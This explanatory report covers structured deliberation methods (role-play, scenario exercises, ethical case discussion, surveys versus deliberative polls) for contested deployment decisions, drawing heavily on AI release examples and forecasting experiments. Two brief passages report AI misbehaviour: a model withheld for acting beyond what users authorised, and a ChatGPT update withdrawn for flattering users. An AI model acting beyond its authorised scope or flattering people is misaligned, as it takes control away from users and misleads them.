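# Structured deliberation before contested deployment decisions: how role-play, scenario exercises and ethical case discussion bring disagreement to light

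## What does it mean to deliberate in a structured way before a deployment decision?

Structured deliberation is group discussion that follows set steps and roles, so that people state their reasons and disagreements before anyone decides. Hospitals, armed forces, governments and companies all use versions of it. This report covers its use in deployment decisions, which are decisions to release, put into use, restrict, withhold or withdraw a system or product. Most of the examples concern artificial intelligence, though nearly all of the methods are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

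### Deployment decisions, and what makes them contested

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term a little more narrowly, for the release of an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service once the developer has judged the risk acceptable. The wider sense is more useful because the choice is rarely a yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists options such as releasing a model to a small group first, offering it only through an online service that the developer controls, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses. A developer can also keep the model for its own staff. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

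Most of these have examples from 2026. In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a group of vetted partners at the US government's request, and Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all users after a government export order, as TechCentral reported in *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. In September OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably within the scope of what users had authorised, according to a statement by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, saying that a model that keeps strictly within scope tends to give up when a task becomes difficult, and that Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

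Many deployment decisions are routine. The best-known description of the contested kind comes from work on environmental risk. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) described issues in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They used "stakes" to mean all the costs, benefits and value commitments that stakeholders have in the issue. A stakeholder is a person or group that the decision affects or that helps make it. It helps to pick out four features of contested deployment decisions.

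Deployment decisions can carry high stakes. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described debates in and around the two companies over whether to stop releasing their most capable models to the public, and whether to train new ones at all.

Benefits and harms also fall unevenly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release of a model with hacking skills as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both the newest model, while a pre-release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. In 150 simulated draws for each model generation, pre-release was best for the defender 80% to 95% of the time. That result is fairly strong within the simulation, but someone still has to choose which defenders get early access, and those left out may object.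 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the GPT-5.6 arrangement that testing was fine but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Evidence is usually incomplete and sometimes about the wrong thing. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) follows two public-sector AI projects, one of them in schools. The wider rollout of the schools project depended on three questions that standard tests of the model could not have answered: whether the data represented all the schools, whether anyone had the capacity to take the referrals the system would produce, and when in the school year the rollout could start.

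The last feature is how hard the decision is to reverse. Anthropic could switch off models that ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot do this because other people hold copies. A decision to withhold a model is easier to reverse. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic said that it would not release its Mythos model to the public, and some months later it released a version, as KBC recounts in *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Withholding is still not neutral, because the people who would have used the model lose out from the delay.

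### Three sources of disagreement

People who disagree about such a decision may be disagreeing about quite different things.

A factual disagreement is a difference over what is or will be the case, which evidence could in principle settle. *What is Collective Deliberation?* (Xiromeriti, 2025) uses the arrival time of a train from Paris to Lyon as an example of a question that leaves nothing to deliberate about once the information is in. Few factual questions about a new AI system are this easy to settle. Experts can agree on the test results and still draw different conclusions from them, and the evidence needed to tell which conclusion is right may become available only after release.

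A value conflict is a clash between things people care about that would remain even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose a brother and sister agree on exactly how likely their elderly father is to fall if he keeps living alone. The sister wants him in a care home because she puts his safety first, but the brother puts their father's independence first and wants him to stay where he is. A better estimate of the risk will not settle their disagreement. The philosopher Charles Stevenson drew the same distinction, between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to Oxford University Press's summary for students, he held that an ethical dispute may remain open even when people agree on all the facts.

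In a conflict of interests, people want things they cannot all have. Two neighbours who both want the only parking space in front of their houses may agree on every fact and principle.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The mediator Christopher Moore's typology of conflicts, which a University of Western Ontario course reproduces, lists remedies for each source of conflict. For conflicts over data, the parties agree on how to collect and assess it, or bring in an outside expert. For conflicts over interests, they look for a trade that serves both sides. For conflicts over values, they may have to agree to disagree, or search for a higher goal they share. *Mediating value conflicts* notes that mediation researchers regard value conflicts as particularly difficult, perhaps impossible, to resolve.

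Real disputes mix disagreements about facts, interests and values. Among the people Mills describes, some think researchers will find a way to control the most advanced models and others are unconvinced, which is a factual disagreement. Some employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety, which is partly an accusation about interests. Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about how much risk to strangers a scientific or medical benefit would justify.

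The line between fact and value is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In *The blurred line between facts and values*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that value judgements creep into claims that people present as factual. For example, "the model is safe enough to release" sounds like a test result, but "enough" contains a judgement about which risks are worth taking and for whose benefit.

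### How deliberation differs from its neighbours

*Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines deliberation as an exchange in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests on a question that concerns them all. The definition is intentionally minimal, so that people can call a deliberation bad without contradicting themselves. *A Minimalist Definition of Deliberation* (Mansbridge, 2015) describes deliberation as one of three ways a democratic society makes decisions, along with voting and bargaining.

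In deliberation, on Xiromeriti's account, a speaker has to offer something that can count as a reason for the group, given what the group has agreed to treat as relevant. For example, a committee on AIDS prevention may have agreed to weigh medical considerations and leave out religious ones. Voting, by contrast, counts preferences without requiring reasons, and in a negotiation each party works out privately what the others might accept. Deliberation doesn't require sincerity, and Xiromeriti grants that participants may withhold information or misstate their reasons to improve their own position, which is one argument for having a structure.

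People who deliberate weigh options and work towards a decision, and Involve uses this to distinguish deliberation from open-ended dialogue in *The difference between participatory or deliberative process*. In a public consultation, as the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes it, officials find out what the public thinks before they settle a regulation, but the people consulted may never hear one another. The same is true of people who answer an opinion poll, and a poll that finds 60% in favour of a release does not by itself show what the other 40% would need to change their minds.

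These processes combine easily. A committee can deliberate and then vote, and a consultation can include a deliberating panel. In practice, it matters more whether the discussion connects to the decision. Xiromeriti distinguishes mere conversation from two kinds of deliberation: binding, by a group with the power to decide, and consultative, which feeds into a larger process. By that standard, a debate among engineers that never reaches the people who approve the release is conversation, however good the arguments were.

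### The families of method

Five families of method recur in the chapters that follow.

- In role-play, participants take on a party's position and interact with others who hold other positions.
- In a scenario exercise, they work through an invented but plausible course of events as if they had to decide in it. When they do this by discussion around a table, usually with assigned roles, organisers speak of a tabletop exercise.
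- In ethical case discussion, a facilitator, who guides the steps without advising on the outcome, takes a group through a case that raises a moral question.
- Assigned opposition gives someone the job of arguing against the favoured option, whatever that person believes. This is the devil's advocate. In a related exercise, the premortem, the whole group assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why.
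- In the mapping of disagreement, participants break their positions into separate claims and look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's position on the decision.

| Method | Input | What participants do | Output | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | A situation and a brief for each party | Speak and bargain from the position they have taken on | Demands and objections that the planners had missed | One to several hours |
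| Scenario exercise | An invented course of events, often in stages | Decide what to do as events unfold | A record of choices and the assumptions behind them | Two hours to several days |
| Ethical case discussion | A case that raises a moral question | Set out what each stakeholder values, then choose and give reasons | Individual judgements, sometimes a shared plan | About two hours |
| Assigned opposition | A plan or favoured option | Attack the plan, or explain its imagined failure | Objections and possible causes of failure | Part of a meeting to half a day |
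| Mapping of disagreement | Positions that people already hold | Separate the claims and look for cruxes | A list or diagram of the points that divide the group | An hour to several weeks |

The lengths are approximate, and organisers change them freely. The formats also overlap, since many scenario exercises assign roles and any of the other formats can include a devil's advocate.

### Where the methods came from

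Much of the practice of role-play and scenario exercises comes from the military. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a paper for the US Army War College, traced the political game, in which individuals play governments, to Germany in the early 1930s. Officers there played alongside politicians, businessmen and people from the arms industry, and one game was about how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941 Japanese planners gamed the coming attack on the United States. After the war the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, took up the technique. Its staff first tried to quantify political and economic factors, but gave that up as an oversimplification.

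Bloomfield, who had helped to run a three-day game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about a coup in Poland, regarded prediction as the most reckless use of such games, partly because Americans could not be sure of reacting as people from other cultures would. He valued games more for clarifying the premises that planners rely on but seldom test. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) likewise valued RAND's own games for teaching, for trying out a strategy before it was tested in real events, and for showing what needed more research.

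Ethical case discussion developed in hospitals, where staff, patients and families had to make treatment decisions that medical knowledge alone could not settle. Its best-documented form is moral case deliberation, a facilitated group discussion of a real case in which one participant faced a moral question. The Embassy of Good Science's *Moral Case Deliberation*, an online guide that adapts the method for research ethics committees, describes a two-hour discussion in ten steps.

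Before management researchers studied assigned opposition, the Catholic Church appointed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. The researchers took up the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, while trying to explain why capable groups made poor decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis, who in 1972 popularised the word "groupthink" for the way close-knit groups suppress doubt, recommended assigning a member to act as critic at meetings.

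Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society, contributed the idea that outsiders should take part in the deliberation. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that when facts are uncertain and stakes are high, everyone with a stake in the issue should help judge the quality of the science. In a consensus conference, 15 to 20 lay citizens question experts, deliberate and write a recommendation. Bächtiger and colleagues count thousands of these conferences and similar citizens' juries worldwide, many on biotechnology, nanotechnology and other new technologies.

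### Why look for disagreement

The name "consensus conference" reflects the hope of early theorists of deliberation, especially the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that good discussion would lead to an agreement everyone had reason to accept. Later theorists kept that aim for cases in which people's values are compatible. When they are not, Bächtiger and colleagues write, it is often enough for deliberation to clarify the conflict. The Embassy of Good Science likewise says that a group may finish with several views that have different practical implications.

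One reason to bring disagreement to light before a deployment decision is that people can back the same action for opposing reasons, which Xiromeriti, borrowing the term, calls "spurious unanimity". For example, all the members of a board might vote to raise wages, one to increase productivity and another out of socialist conviction. Similarly, a release committee might vote unanimously to hold back a model because one member thinks the tests were too thin, another fears bad publicity, and a third thinks nobody should build such systems. Better tests would answer only the first member's objection, and the committee would no longer be unanimous. Conversely, two people who have argued for weeks may find that they disagree only about one estimate, which two weeks' work could improve.

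A decision-maker who knows where the disagreement lies can tell whether more testing would help or whether someone has to choose and answer for the choice. Deliberation sometimes also produces new options. The University of Utah's *In defense of facts* argues that parties to environmental disputes who hear what the others value can find solutions that neither side had proposed, without coming to share each other's beliefs. For example, two people who disagree about climate change might both support a renewable energy project because it would help the local economy.

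The disagreement stays useful after the decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the release of AI weights, recommends that a release memorandum list the groups affected, give the evidence behind its estimates and define in advance what would reopen the decision. Examples include a large fall in the cost of running the model or the discovery that users had removed its safeguards. The people who opposed a decision are well placed to suggest these conditions if someone asked for their reasons.

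Deliberation takes time, and Bächtiger and colleagues accept that this can undermine decisive action in an urgent matter. It also depends on people being able to speak without fear of punishment, which is hard to arrange when the person who favours the release also sets salaries. There is also conflicting evidence on whether discussion improves judgement in general. The political scientist James Fishkin's experiments suggest that it does, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups often amplify their members' errors. Xiromeriti's explanation is that they studied different activities. Fishkin's participants weighed arguments without having to decide anything together, whereas Sunstein drew on tasks closer to guessing the number of beans in a jar. If that is right, neither body of work is strong evidence about release committees, and each method of structured deliberation needs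 evidence of its own.

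## Why do surveys miss conflicts between values?

A questionnaire is the cheapest way to find out what people think about a deployment decision. A company can ask its staff whether a model is ready for release, and a regulator can ask the public whether it wants such a model at all. But the answers often make people's views look more settled than they are. This is partly because of how pollsters usually write questions, which better questions would fix. It also happens because giving an opinion is different from making a decision with other people in the room.

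### What ordinary questions leave out

Most questionnaires offer a fixed list of answers that seldom lets people say yes on a condition. In November 2025, researchers at Stanford University organised online discussions among 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if agents needed the user's approval before completing an action. A yes-or-no question would have recorded each participant as a supporter or an opponent and left out the condition, which is the part a developer could act on.

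Free-text answers preserve more of these conflicts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) codes open-ended answers by whether the person wants each value, does not want it, has mixed feelings about it or does not mention it. On an ordinary rating scale, people with mixed feelings tend to choose the middle, as do people who don't care.

Surveys that ask people to rate values one at a time also let them endorse every value on the list. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,202 US adults about a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for decisions such as loans and hiring. The first argument in favour, that government should prevent mass harm instead of reacting to it, was convincing to 83%. The first argument against, that so much caution would hurt innovation and raise prices,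 was convincing to 60%. These figures add up to 143%, so over 40% of the sample must have found both arguments convincing.

In the end 79% favoured the proposal, though only 70% rated it better than "just tolerable". The 79% figure does not show how many supporters felt torn or what they would give up to have the tests. User ratings of AI models have a similar weakness. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for flattering people, although early users had liked it.

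Pollsters can force people to choose. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked 2,000 adults to choose between faster AI progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more oversight. More oversight won by 54% to 23%, with another 23% unsure. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,789 US adults chose between pairs of values for AI. They saw each of ten pairs twice, with the order reversed, and after exclusions they made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. They took nine seconds longer on the pairs where they switched. The paper interprets this as indifference between the two values rather than careless clicking. It could also mean that people cared a lot about both values and could not decide, and their choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

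Conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, asks respondents to compare products or policies that differ in several features at once. The researcher then works out how much weight each feature carries. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists uses including privacy in smart homes, robots that care for older people, and employee monitoring. Surveys can therefore measure trade-offs, although common questionnaires don't.

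People can use the same word for a value and mean different things by it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people stated for AI answers with the answers they rewarded. Stated priorities matched the qualities that people perceived in the answers, but on average they had almost no relation to the text features that the researchers used as proxies for those qualities. Two people may therefore put the same quality first and reward different answers.

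Many respondents also form their view only when they are asked. In the Maryland survey 35% had heard little or nothing about concerns over AI, yet the share who refused or answered "don't know" on the final question rounded to zero. By then they had read a briefing and ten arguments, so their answers had some basis, but the views behind them were only minutes old. In Colorado nearly three quarters of voters had heard little or nothing of surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* reports broad support for a ban once the pollsters had explained the practice, but the explanation came from a group that campaigns for the ban. Views this new may be sincere, but the people who hold them have not yet heard from anyone who would lose if they were acted on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI Mediation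 for Deliberation* also lists, among the known limits of polls, their sensitivity to wording and the small number of judgements they can cover.

Averages can hide a conflict that the individual answers recorded. On a seven-point scale, a committee whose members all answer 4 has the same mean as one split evenly between 1 and 7. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 300 Americans and 250 Indians about AI wearables such as smart glasses. The Americans wanted individuals to decide how to use them in public, while the Indians leaned slightly towards government rules (Stanford CDDRL, *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*). A pooled average would blur that difference. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that deliberation can rearrange opinions in complex ways that even standard measures of polarisation may miss.

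Finally, respondents like to look good. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, reports a field experiment in which an unknown doctor telephoned nurses and ordered an unauthorised medicine, really a placebo, at twice the dose listed on the box. Of 22 nurses, 95% gave it. When researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 94% said they would have refused. Vanity may explain some of the gap, but many of the 33 probably believed what they said, since it is hard to imagine the pressure of a doctor's order while filling in a form. But people do not always give the answer that sounds best. After American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, 51% of 989 Americans told pollsters they would follow an order to shoot everyone in such a village.

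### The Panalba study

Armstrong's own experiment concerned people who answer as private individuals and later have to act in a role. He based it on a real deployment decision from 1969, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban Panalba, an antibiotic that Upjohn had sold for more than 13 years. In the case participants read, Panalba brings in about 12% of the company's gross US income and causes an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Rival drugs work as well, cost about the same and have no serious side effects. A panel of impartial scientists has unanimously recommended the ban. Armstrong invented some details, including the estimates of losses, to make it obvious how extreme the case was.

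The board has 45 minutes to choose one of five options:

1. Recall Panalba immediately and destroy it.
2. Stop production but sell what is already made.
3. Stop all promotion but supply doctors who ask for the drug.
4. Keep marketing it until the ban takes effect.
5. Keep marketing it and take legal, political and other action to prevent the ban.

Each board had seven roles, and participants were told to act as they would in the role described. The chairman had to get the group to a decision. The president had received two suggestions for stopping the FDA: an injunction from a judge he knew, and pressure through the politician in charge of the agency. Three members began with a good opinion of Panalba, among them the former president who had launched it and a doctor who prescribed it. No member began with a bad opinion of it, but the instructions didn't tell anyone to maximise profit, and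 all were free to change their minds. Nearly 2,000 people in ten countries took part in the various versions between 1972 and 1977, most of them management students and the rest on executive training courses.

None of the 57 control groups withdrew the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban. Armstrong also described the case in a questionnaire to 71 managers, students and faculty members, including the legal and political action Upjohn had taken to keep Panalba on the market. 97% of respondents called the company's decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it as chairman.

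Other groups played the case with changes to the board's duties or membership. Some read that the board had resolved in 1950 to serve the stockholders alone. Others read that it had resolved to consider everyone who contributed to the firm, including employees, customers and suppliers. In a third version, representatives of the customers, employees, suppliers and local community held four of the seven seats. The boards in the last two versions also received estimates that preventing the ban would cost stockholders $4 million and customers $33.8 million in deaths and illness, while a recall would cost stockholders $20 million and customers nothing.

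| Version of the board | Groups | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no stated duty | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Duty to all stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for stakeholders | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Across the two stakeholder versions, 22% of 116 groups fought the ban. The estimates of harm alone did not produce this result. Armstrong gave them to 24 control groups without changing the board's duty, and these groups behaved slightly worse than 30 that saw only the financial figures, though the difference was not significant. Attaching a list of likely harms to a release proposal may likewise fail to improve a company's decision if the people deciding do not consider those harms their responsibility.

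The outside judges and the role-players answered different questions, so the gap between 2% and 79% does not show that the survey was wrong about people. It is easy to call another company's decision irresponsible. Even the question about what one would do as chairman did not involve colleagues, a deadline or a president who knew a helpful judge. The questionnaire also asked outright about social responsibility, whereas 90% of 32 role-players in a follow-up could not guess that this was the topic. The two samples contained different people, and neither was random. The gap therefore mixes the effects of the role, the group and the script, and Armstrong had no condition that would separate them, such as individuals playing the chairman alone.

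A less well-known part of the study is better evidence because it follows the same people. Before playing, 268 participants said which role they would take as managers, and 76% chose responsibility to all stakeholders. Afterwards they rated how they had behaved, on a scale from -2 for serving stockholders to +2 for serving all stakeholders. In the control groups the average fell by 0.9 points to -0.4, so participants reported serving all stakeholders less than they had expected to.

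Many participants were also uneasy about their decision. Armstrong describes some who misread the information so that the harm looked smaller, and others who said they were only following their role. This looks like a conflict between loyalty to the company and patient safety, both within individuals and between them. Someone who saw only the questionnaire, with its 97% agreement, would have missed this conflict and concluded that the board had nothing to discuss. The real Upjohn went to court to stop the ban, which Armstrong counts as evidence that role-play can forecast decisions.

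### One question, put to a wargame and a survey

Survey respondents also have no opponent who can reply. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both a wargame and a survey experiment to study the same question about tailored nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or a special effect such as an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists think these weapons make nuclear war more likely, because leaders may see them as less terrible. Others think they deter attacks by making a limited response believable.

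The wargame was an online contest between three imaginary countries for resources, infrastructure and territory. Two of the countries had nuclear weapons. In 209 games their nuclear weapons were all high-yield, and in another 216 they also had tailored ones. Players could bluff, retaliate, and form or break alliances. They used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games whether or not tailored ones were available, and Reddie and Goldblum found no significant difference between the two sets of games.

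In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of an imaginary state during a crisis. A rival planned a military base nearby, and a cyberattack from an unknown source and then a nuclear threat followed. Respondents who had tailored weapons among their options had roughly three times the odds of recommending nuclear use, a statistically significant effect. Its size is approximate because the paper's text and table give different figures. On either figure, the share who recommended nuclear use rises from about a third to 60% or a little more.

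The difference may be partly because survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. Few people put nuclear use at the top, so a real effect would have been hard to detect, but the pattern is what one would expect if respondents could add a recommendation without giving anything up. In the game, players had to spend resources to use a weapon, and doing so could prompt other players to respond.

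The game's result could still be wrong. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no record to check either result against. Players were trying to win points, and 73% of their contests turned nuclear, which makes the game a doubtful guide to what governments do. Players also knew which round was the last and could attack in it without fear of revenge. Leaving that round out raised the estimated effect from 2% higher odds to 24%, which was still not statistically significant. But anyone who had run only the survey would have reported a large effect without knowing that it might depend on the method.

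### When people answer again after deliberating

Deliberative polls allow a more direct comparison for AI. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give people balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran one in Norway with a control group, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024). It covered the use of AI in decisions about where to settle refugees, how to help welfare recipients into work, and whether to grant parole. Participants became more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses.

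The experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) surveyed the same people before a period of private reflection, after it, and again after a group discussion. Among those who reflected with an AI guide, more of the change in opinion came before the discussion, but by the end their opinions had moved no further than those of the others. Some of the change credited to discussion may therefore require only time to think, which a longer questionnaire could provide.

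An initial survey can also make a conflict look bigger than it is. In a forum on chatbots in October 2023, people who had never used AI were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that both groups changed their views after deliberation and the gaps between them generally narrowed. A year later, about 900 people in five countries deliberated about AI agents, while about 1,000 others only took the surveys. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that deliberators became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive and more likely to agree that agents save companies time and money. Meta, which develops such agents, was a partner in the forum.

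Chatbot users and non-users moved in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a few points won't correct a survey. A change of opinion also doesn't necessarily reveal a value conflict. Arnesen and colleagues link the Norwegian shift to knowledge, which suggests that much of it was about facts. People's answers can also change without any deliberation, which is why the control groups in deliberative polls matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard, and the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17% to 28%.

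### When a survey is the better tool

A survey is better for finding out how common a view is. In the Panalba study, the 57 control boards needed about 400 people to produce 57 decisions, whereas the values survey with forced choices collected a set of answers from each of its 1,789 respondents in a median of 14 minutes. Large samples also allow comparisons between groups. In the Maryland survey, support for testing AI before use was 84% among Republicans but 63% among independents. A deliberation among 202 people, the size of the national sample in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, gives much rougher estimates for groups like these. A large sample can still be unrepresentative, though. The Maryland survey used panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, had a response rate of 7.9%, and relied on weighting to match the population.

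Deliberation also makes participants less typical of the public. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if deliberation changes participants' minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and will not feel represented by it. A regulator that wants to know how the public will receive a decision should therefore ask people who have not deliberated about it.

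Surveys also protect people from social pressure. An engineer who would never contradict the head of product in a meeting may do so on an anonymous form. *Beyond Polarization* found that the support people voiced during a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, which suggests that good reasons partly explain the shift. But a similar link would appear if people simply followed the apparent majority, and only private answers collected before the discussion record what they thought until then.

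It usually makes sense to use both surveys and deliberation. Britain's fertility regulator did so when it consulted the public on mitochondrial donation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for public participation in policy, combined them more closely. The organisers first ran an online survey on AI regulation, using software that sorts people into opinion groups. They then identified the statements that divided the groups and made those the theme of a workshop in December 2024, where participants could vote as they talked. In a closing survey, participants gave an average score of 1.57, on a scale from -2 to 2, to the statement that live voting allowed diverse views to come out.

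Surveys in which participants write the statements can also miss objections that someone thinks of near the end. Sitra's *Summary* of a Finnish online discussion about AI in public services notes that the analysts left out around fifteen late statements because too few people had voted on them. The organisers of a later meeting should therefore read the late statements themselves.

A release committee could do something similar on a small scale. Before the meeting, each member would privately rank the options and write down what would change the ranking. Members would answer as the person who must sign the decision, not as a private citizen. The facilitator would show the full spread of answers without names and spend the meeting on the options that divide the group. A second private ranking afterwards would help show whether the members who stopped objecting had changed their minds.

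## What does acting out a role reveal that thinking about it does not?

A survey can ask an engineer to answer as the person who must sign off a release, but in role-play the engineer also has to respond to what the other parties say. Most experiments on the effect of this interaction have compared role-players' decisions with those of the real parties to a conflict. Role-players reached the same decisions about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as people who only thought about the conflict. Almost all of this evidence comes from two researchers who promote the method, and it concerns what people decide rather than what they value.

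### How a session runs

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, based one role-play on a real strike by nurses. Management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it gave intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, two players represented management, two represented the union and one acted as mediator.

The organiser starts by writing a brief for each role and a description of the situation for everyone. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends a description of about a page, because players will not remember much more, and warns that emotionally charged words can bias the result.

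Players read their role before they read about the situation, because people interpret facts to suit their side. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that Green describes, half the participants learned they would act as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. Both groups then read the same material but gave different estimates of a fair judgment. Negotiations also ended differently when pairs learned their roles only after reading the case.

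Members of the same party usually prepare together before they meet the other side. In the nurses' dispute, players put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged a meeting. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts in the description. The mediator joined when the parties asked, or after 30 minutes without an agreement. At the end, each player separately wrote down what the group had decided, in case players had understood it differently. Players who ran out of time wrote down what they thought would have happened.

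Organisers also have to tell players whether to act as they themselves would in the role or as they think the real person would. This instruction can change the outcome considerably. Armstrong found no evidence on which version predicts better and suggests running some sessions of each. When a group is preparing a deployment decision, an engineer who plays a regulator as herself finds out how a regulator's duties would change her own judgement, whereas if she imitates a real regulator, the group mostly learns what she thinks regulators are like.

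A forecaster can end a role-play once the players have written down their decision, but a group that wants to find its own disagreements also needs a debrief. The players first need to step out of their roles, for example by taking off their badges and going back to their own names, so that nobody mistakes a line spoken in character for a personal opinion. The facilitator then asks which arguments were hardest to answer and which objections the players would still make as themselves. The group can deal with those objections before it makes the real decision.

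### Arguing the other side

In role reversal, people argue the position they oppose. A manager who wants to release a medical model might speak for a hospital that would have to handle its errors, while a colleague who wants to wait speaks for patients the model could help now. If each side reads the evidence to suit itself, as the lawyers in Babcock's study did, people who switch sides may notice facts they had passed over. The economist Martin Shubik, whom Green quotes, thought that playing a role foreign to one's own interests could provide insights that are hard to get otherwise.

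Green also describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried to predict its competitors' behaviour after the government split up the state generator. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because these were so far from their own beliefs about the market. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

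That is one manager's recollection, and the forecasting experiments did not test role reversal. In the nurses' dispute, Green asked 100 of the 110 players which side they sympathised with and cast them on that side, which is nearly the opposite of role reversal. Role reversal seems worth trying when a group has split into camps, but its benefits are much less certain than those of ordinary role-play.

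### The forecasting experiments

Green's 2002 experiment compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. For each conflict, participants chose from a list of possible decisions, and guessing would have been right 27% of the time. People with no special knowledge of the conflicts, using unaided judgement, were right 28% of the time. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, were right 37% of the time. The 933 role-players, most of them students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and 64% of the groups' decisions matched the real ones.

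Commentators suggested that other conflicts might suit game theory better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. It kept five of the original six and left out Panalba, the drug case in which a company's board met with no opposing party. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts.

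| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
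| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play gave the most accurate forecasts in all eight conflicts. The 77 academics, students and practitioners who came to talks on the subject had expected game theorists to do better, guessing that they would be right 50% of the time and role-play 40%. Still, a single session is unreliable, since more than a third of the role-play forecasts were wrong. When Green combined the sessions for each conflict, he got accurate forecasts for seven of the eight. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions, half of them with a different description of the situation.

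Thinking about each party's position does not seem to explain why the role-players did better. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to imagine how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation and then predict the decision. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31%; guessing would have given 28%. Groups that acted out the same conflicts together were right 60% of the time. ACCA's *A matter of perspective* reports that 25 experiments by other researchers also found no gain in accuracy from imagining another person's point of view.

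Discussing the problem with a colleague did not improve predictions either. Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss two of the conflicts from the decision-makers' perspective. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles. This matters for release committees, which often discuss how users or regulators will react without anyone playing those roles.

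### Why interaction might matter

Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict is a chain of moves. To predict how a negotiation ends, a person has to guess the other side's reply to an offer, then the response to that reply, with the uncertainty growing at every step. Role-players only need to answer the last thing someone said, so they don't have to hold the whole chain in their heads.

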